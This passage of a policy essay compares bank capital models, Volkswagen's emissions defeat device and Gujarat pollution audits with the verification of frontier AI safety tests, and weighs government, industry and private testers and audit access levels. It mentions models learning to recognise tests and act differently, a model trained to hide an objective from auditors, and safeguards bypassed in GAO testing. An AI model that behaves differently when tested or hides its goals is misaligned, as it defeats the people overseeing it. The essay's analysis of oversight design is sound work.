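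In 2007, bank regulators tried to correct this with the Basel II rules, international standards agreed through the Basel Committee. A bank with an approved risk model could now estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and the regulators' formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. At a 0.38% chance of default, the loan counted at 65% of its value, so the bank needed about €5.20 of capital.

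*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared those estimates with what happened to the loans, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had adopted the models, and most of those were among the largest. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates both for loans where they determined its capital and for loans where they didn't yet.

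A company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank is estimating it. Behn and colleagues could therefore take a company that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year and compare an estimate that affected capital with one that didn't. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. The averages for all the loans show which group was wrong:

| Loans at the 45 banks | Average chance of default reported | Share that defaulted |
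|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not yet determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of the loans in the first row. The understatement was worst for the loans that looked safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Banks with little spare capital had the most to gain from low estimates, and they gave lower estimates for the same company than better-funded banks did.

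These banks were supervised. To get a model approved, a bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year afterwards. Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors missed the problem because they had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time. Supervisors also didn't see the loans' interest rates, which were higher where the banks' risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. A bank that charges more for a loan while reporting less risk probably knows the loan is riskier than it reports.

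Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. The understatement was worse among loans made in the year after the reform than among those made in the year before, but banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors might have noticed if they had. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of new clients out of the model. A bank may also have attracted borrowers whose risk its model underestimated, because it could offer them better terms. In that case the estimates would have been too low even if everybody had been honest. Behn and colleagues therefore doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

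The banks' approved models underestimated the overall default rate, but they were somewhat better at predicting which borrowers would default than models still waiting for approval. A developer's tests might similarly show correctly that one AI model is more dangerous than another but understate how dangerous both are. In that case, a regulator should keep the tests but be careful about using the developer's own figure to decide how much protection the model needs.

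The evidence comes from one country in the years around a financial crisis, and the interest rate data cover only a small part of the loans. The reform also increased lending, and the study doesn't assess whether the benefits outweighed the lost safety margin.

### The output floor

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its own model. In 2017 the Basel Committee's oversight body agreed on an output floor of 72.5%, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The floor applies to risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other holdings, each scaled up or down for risk.

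Suppose a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 50, and the standard formula gives 100 for the same holdings. The bank must use the floor of 72.5. With an 8% requirement, it needs 5.8 in capital, compared with 4 under its own model and 8 under the standard formula. If the model had given 80, the bank would have used 80, which is above the floor.

In this example the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from 72.5 to 50. It can still gain by lowering an estimate from 100 to 72.5, so the floor limits the damage from optimistic models but doesn't remove the incentive to use them. But if the holdings really are safe enough to justify an estimate below 72.5, the bank gets no benefit from the extra safety and may as well take on more risk. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* gives Basel Committee figures under which the share of banks constrained by the floor would rise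 from 6% at the end of 2021 to almost a quarter by 2028.

Nine years after the agreement, the floor is only partly in place:

- **European Union:** Most of the Basel III package has applied since 1 January 2025, but the floor reaches its full level only in 2032, as KPMG explains. The international timetable had it doing so in 2028.
- **United Kingdom:** Regulators published final rules in January 2026, and most of them take effect on 1 January 2027, two years later than first planned, according to Eurofi (2026).
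- **United States:** Regulators have dropped the floor from their plans, *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports. American negotiators had insisted on a floor in 2017, according to *Europe’s next chore*.

The American change may be less drastic than it sounds, because a floor under a bank's model matters only where the bank is allowed to use one. The proposal replaces two parallel ways of calculating capital with one, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that it leaves out the 72.5% floor for trading risks where banks may still use their own models. But the floor was meant to be the same everywhere, and other countries have been reluctant to go first. JD Supra reports that the UK delayed its rules by another year, partly to see what the United States would do. An international limit on AI models could face the same problem if one large country delayed or withdrew.

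A floor for AI would let a developer use its own tests to reduce the obligations set by a cruder official test, but only by a limited amount. Suppose an official test put Halden 5, the invented model from earlier sections, in the most dangerous class, and Halden's own more careful tests suggested that it belonged two classes lower. The rule might let Halden move down one class. This would reward better measurement while limiting what Halden could gain by understating the danger. Bank capital is measured in euros, so a bank can hold 72.5% of an amount, but monitoring, refusals and restricted access have no common unit, so regulators would have to choose the classes by judgement.

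### Cars

Car makers had much less freedom to choose how they measured emissions. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set both the test and the limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. Makers did most of the testing themselves, and the agency retested some of the cars.

Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test, using signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the software turned the car's emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

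Repeating the official test couldn't reveal this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in diesel cars and driving them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the test on rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to adjust their software. California's regulator tested the adjusted cars and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

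Test results can also become less realistic without illegal software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the American road tests, also compared European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions with their emissions in ordinary driving. The average gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015, when a car rated at 100 grams per kilometre would have emitted about 142 on the road. Much of the growth came from carmakers learning to use the test's tolerances, for example by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures. This made the rule easier to meet even though it hadn't been loosened on paper.

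From 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and an on-road test for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants. It also began to require fuel meters in new cars. For petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021, the meters showed carbon dioxide emissions about 20% above the official figure. That is a considerable improvement. But the new laboratory test had been in use for only a few years, and makers may still learn its weaknesses, as they did with the old one.

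This is the closest of the four cases to the problem of models that recognise tests, but it differs in two ways. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software, so investigators could find the people responsible and prosecutors could charge them. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and the threat of prosecution does little to prevent that. Car emissions are also easier to measure, because the same kind of instrument can detect nitrogen oxide in a laboratory and on a motorway. No instrument measures a model's ability to attack a power grid, and testers can't let it attack a real one.

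However, AI has something like the road test for a model's ordinary behaviour, because a developer can compare an agent's rate of misconduct in real use with its rate in tests.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the water and air, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The written rules included strong safeguards. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

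Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years:

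1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

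The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, engineers repeated measurements at some of these too and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Auditors who invented readings seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good.

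Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and apparently made few cuts to their pollution.

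Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and engineers would start to collude. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

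The method should work better for AI in one respect, because a second tester can run the same version of a model with the same tools and settings. Any difference beyond chance then needs an explanation, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest testers can get different readings. Finding testers would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms taking samples by standard procedures in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, so random assignment would sometimes mean choosing between two or three.

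Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that punished violations. Under the September accord, companies will hire their own auditors, as they did under Gujarat's old system, but these auditors will have no public limit to check against. Making their reports more honest would be worthwhile, but the pattern of pollution cuts in Gujarat suggests that honest reports change behaviour mainly when a bad report has consequences.

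### Whether AI lacks the data that exposed these failures

Someone could object that all this evidence depends on outcomes that can be measured, such as loan defaults and exhaust emissions, and that frontier AI has no equivalent. Nobody can yet check developers' risk estimates against a count of the catastrophes their models have caused, and waiting until that is possible would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

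For rare and severe harms, the objection is largely right. Suppose 20 models are in use for a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. The chance of no catastrophe is 82% (0.99^20). If each model's risk were ten times smaller, it would be 98%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence about which estimate is correct.

Banks have a milder version of this problem. The safest-looking German loans defaulted at about nine times the reported rate. Even so, about a third of groups of 200 such loans would contain no defaults, and a supervisor looking at one of those groups might have concluded that the bank's model was fine. The error became clear when researchers combined the records of 45 banks over five years. AI developers could pool their records in the same way, at least for events common enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks and agents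 exceeding their permissions. However, nobody knows how well those events predict a catastrophe.

The objection is also weaker than it looks because researchers in Gujarat and West Virginia found two of the failures without any data on harm. They measured again what a company or its auditor had already measured, but under conditions that the company didn't control. Outside testers can do this for AI now, as UK AISI did with Astra.

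AI regulators can repeat a developer's measurement to check whether the developer met a limit, but a second measurement can't show how much risk a given score represents. Drug regulators learn that by following patients, and bank regulators by counting losses. Until AI regulators have similar data, they will have much less evidence for deciding where to set the limit.

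## Who should write the standards and check the results

A second measurement is useful only if the people making it know how to test a frontier model, can access it, and are free to report a bad result. ARI thinks a federal agency could meet those conditions, given enough money and legal power. Cato distrusts government testers, and the companies have proposed bodies of their own.

Every candidate faces one or more of four hazards. A checker may come to serve the companies it oversees (known as capture), face pressure from politicians, depend on fees from the company it is checking, or be given too little access by that company.

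### Two government testers

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the resources of CAISI and UK AISI, and later reports bring the comparison up to date:

| | CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
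| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Publication of test results | Reportedly stopped in June 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, counts only the American centre's regular $10 million a year and puts that at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets roughly $80–90 million. UK AISI also has up to twice as much money per employee as the American centre, which matters because long tests of agents use a lot of computing power.

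Transformer reports that CAISI's staff are widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington. The centre has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations and can test models in classified settings, where testers can use weapons information that no private firm could hold. But ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that some people in the industry doubt CAISI has enough expertise or money to test the newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, since it may report its findings in private.

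The evidence that CAISI lacks influence is stronger. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline. CAISI had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the tests made little difference to the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. UK AISI seems to have more influence, because it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its findings feed into regulation.

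CAISI's independence also weakened during 2026:

- **April:** The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.
- **May:** The Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- **June:** The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August.
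- **October:** The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.
- **November:** Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director.

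Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The British example somewhat supports the second view. Jade Leung, whom the government made vice-chair of UK AISI in September, also advises its AI taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

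The important difference is that UK AISI still publishes its findings. It reported Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks after OpenAI had described the model as better behaved, and in December it admitted its prediction about Zero Energy had been wrong. If American officials softened a finding, the public would have nothing to compare it with.

UK AISI has a different weakness because it depends on American companies choosing to share their models. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that Britain can't match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and has tried to put itself at the centre of the debate on oversight. The institute therefore has a reason not to offend the companies. No developer seems to have cut off its access over a critical report, but the institute might soften a report to avoid that, and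 outsiders wouldn't know.

### Whether more money and a statute would be enough

OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release, and the company has asked for more money for the centre. A legal right to test would largely solve the access problem. It would also suit OpenAI, because CAISI still couldn't block a model, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

Proposals in Congress differ on how much funding CAISI should get. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre's duties into law but authorise only $20 million, the limit under a House budget rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the smaller sum CAISI could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

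A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it probably couldn't protect the director from dismissal. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. The president could therefore dismiss the head of any new AI regulator, even if Congress meant it to be independent.

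ARI could reply that its plan relies more on published criteria and judges than on the regulator's job security. That reply is good when the regulator halts a model but much weaker when the regulator does nothing. If a president's appointee decided not to test Halden 5, or kept the result secret, probably nobody could get a judge to intervene in time.

Bodies outside the executive branch can do some of the checking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of four public AI services in spring 2026 and got past all of them in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Because the GAO tested public services, it didn't need the developers' permission, but it couldn't test unreleased models. It also ran too few trials to compare the companies.

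A president also cannot dismiss New York's new office or the EU's AI Office, though Congress could override state law. At a conference in October, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called for minimum testing standards and certified auditors in every country. The White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected handing cybersecurity to slow international institutions at the same conference, as The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports. For now, an international body seems unlikely to get compulsory access to American models.

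### A standards body run by developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and now chairs it, proposed a standards body backed by the US government. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He wanted testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

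FINRA is a private body, funded by its members, that writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It works largely because the law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't lawfully expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with similar powers would presumably also need a government agency above it, which would bring back some of the political pressure that using a private body was meant to avoid.

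OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body with much less legal backing, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, gave that up when a draft executive order stalled, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced a launch.

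According to 李's fuller account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

SAFA would have good access to its founders' models and could pay for skilled staff. The obvious danger is capture, because the companies it checks would create it and presumably pay for it. Some of the reported candidates for its posts also have ties to the companies or to government. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and works with CAISI. Beth Barnes, another possible adviser, runs METR, which tests the companies' models. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few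 people know the subject, but they mean the same small group could write the standard, certify the auditor and do the audit.

The companies' best reply is that there may otherwise be no common standard. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did more. Even a standard written by developers would let outsiders compare results that they can't compare now.

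But SAFA can't bind a company that stays out. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA might cover them once their models are capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. If Halden joined and held back a model while Meta released a similar one, Halden would face the competitive problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

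Smaller companies may have the opposite worry, that the largest developers will write rules only they can afford to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers can coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). SAFA could reduce this worry by limiting itself to how companies test and report, because agreeing on how to count failed runs restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates.

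Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but those models were already public. Testing unreleased models would expose a competitor's secrets, and two companies that tested each other every few months might come to an understanding that neither would be too harsh.

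### Standards on the accounting model

Gadinis proposes a body independent of both the president and the developers. In his view, AI companies already have much of what they need to govern themselves, including safety frameworks, system cards and internal review committees, but they lack a common written standard and auditors who check that each company has followed it. He points out that California has begun to register auditors without specifying the standard they should check companies against.

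His model is the International Accounting Standards Committee, which accountants' professional bodies set up in London in 1973. It was more or less a club for 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the bodies that govern the board, but not the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

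This design handles capture and political pressure better than SAFA's does. Members who have given up their jobs in the industry have less reason to favour it, and no single president can dismiss them all. The main difficulty is moving from SAFA's design to this one. The accountants reformed their standards body because the SEC had something they wanted. The companies that founded SAFA have little reason to give up control of it unless a government makes that a condition of accepting its standards. The EU could probably apply that pressure, because developers want an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

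The accounting board also took 28 years to become independent. A new body could copy the board's final structure from the start, but it would still have to agree on what the standards should say. Accountants had kept books for centuries before anyone tried to set international standards, whereas nobody has comparable experience of measuring whether an AI model will deceive its users.

### Private verifiers

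Another approach is to have private firms check developers and the government oversee those firms. Dean Ball set out one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), before he joined OpenAI. A government would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. If Halden were certified and a customer used Halden 5 to break into a hospital's systems, the hospital generally couldn't recover its losses from Halden.

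The protection gives companies a strong reason to join without a mandate. It also removes part of their existing incentive to be careful, so victims would be worse off if the certificate turned out to be worthless. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a negligent verifier's licence, and the companies it had certified would then lose their protection too. This should make companies wary of a verifier with a bad reputation. But those with the most dangerous models would gain the most from a certificate, so they would have the most reason to find a lenient verifier.

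California's Senate Bill 813 started from a similar idea. An early version from 2025 would have given developers some protection in court if a private body designated by the state had certified them. OpenAI endorsed the state's legislation on verifiers in September 2026. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) describes that legislation as a process to accredit and evaluate organisations that governments could use to examine developers. Assembly Bill 1405, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan first proposed it, would require auditors to enrol with the state and allow the public to report their misconduct.

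The federal FRONTIER Act would require only the largest companies to use licensed verifiers. Developers in the tier below would need only an annual independent audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, as BillTrack50 explains. PolicyRisk puts the threshold for the top tier at $5 billion in revenue and notes that the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and directs the GAO to monitor whether there are enough of them. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

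Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that the bill gets the balance right because it sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, adds that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow, incompetent or expensive.

However, those are reasons for a verifier to please its customer, and a developer may also prefer a verifier that is easily satisfied. Suppose Halden 5 is a borderline case, and each of five licensed verifiers would have a 30% chance of passing it. If their judgements were independent and Halden could consult all five in private, it would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one that would pass the model (1 − 0.7^5).

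Something like this seems to have happened with credit ratings, which bond issuers usually pay for. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. The threat of losing their reputations was evidently not enough to keep the agencies' ratings accurate.

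Accounting has the same problem with fees. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work it did for Enron. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. In 2023 that board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, their findings show that licensed auditors need someone to repeat part of their work.

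The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which someone other than the company chooses the verifier and a central fund pays for the work. The cost to large developers would be small. A levy of 0.2% on $5 billion in revenue would raise $10 million from a single developer, as much as CAISSI's regular annual allocation. Companies would object that an assigned verifier might leak their secrets or not understand their systems. Letting them reject one verifier without giving a reason would address some of that concern.

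Private verification is also open to political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss, would grant and withdraw the verifiers' licences. Still, to suppress a bad result, an administration would have to influence several firms instead of one small office, and some of them would probably disclose the pressure.

Someone also has to act on a verifier's findings. The Great American AI Act, the larger draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, would have required companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as measurement standards and a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

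### How much a checker needs to see

Much of the disagreement about who should check the results is about how much access the checker gets. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four assurance levels, AAL-1, is a short audit with limited access, much like the outside tests developers already arrange. At each higher level the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. AAL-4 would be thorough enough to detect deliberate deception by the company, so rival countries could rely on it in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

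On this scale, Apollo's three days with Astra would be at the first level. If a law required an "independent audit" without specifying a level, Halden could satisfy it with three days of testing through the public product. A competitor might let auditors read internal messages for six months, and both companies could claim to have been audited.

An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 suggests how much access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so the result could easily have been different with others. But it is a reason to doubt that a skilled, honest tester can make up for poor access.

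In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Such access could take an audit beyond the first level. But the companies can still limit what evaluators see and drop them altogether, according to the full Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their view of what is normal. A law could guarantee access, and rotating evaluators could reduce the risk that they adopt the staff's view. However, rotation would replace evaluators just as they had learned how the company worked.

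### What would settle the matter

A larger version of the Anthropic experiment could test how much testers' skill and access each matter. Halden and its rivals would prepare 20 models and plant a hidden flaw in half of them. CAISSI, UK AISI, a few private verifiers and a rival developer would each get the same time with the models, first through the ordinary product and then with full access. If the government teams found as many flaws as the private ones at the same level of access, it would be hard to argue that governments lack the skill. If every team did badly without full access, legislators should worry less about who does the checking and more about how much access the law gives them. The models without planted flaws would show which testers raised false alarms.

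Regulators could find out how much payment and choice matter by comparing verifiers that companies chose with verifiers assigned to them. The last of ARI's three phases would produce this evidence automatically, since each developer would have one verifier of each kind. If the assigned verifiers found many more serious problems in the same models, regulators should stop letting companies choose.

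Political pressure is harder to measure, because the most important cases are reports that nobody sees. Congress could require CAISSI to send the GAO a sealed copy of each technical finding before any political appointee read it. After a year, the GAO would compare the sealed copies with what the centre told developers and the public, and report how often a conclusion had changed or disappeared. Some changes would be legitimate, such as removing details that could help an attacker. But if warnings about companies in favour with the White House disappeared more often than warnings about Anthropic, that would be strong evidence that the centre was no longer independent.
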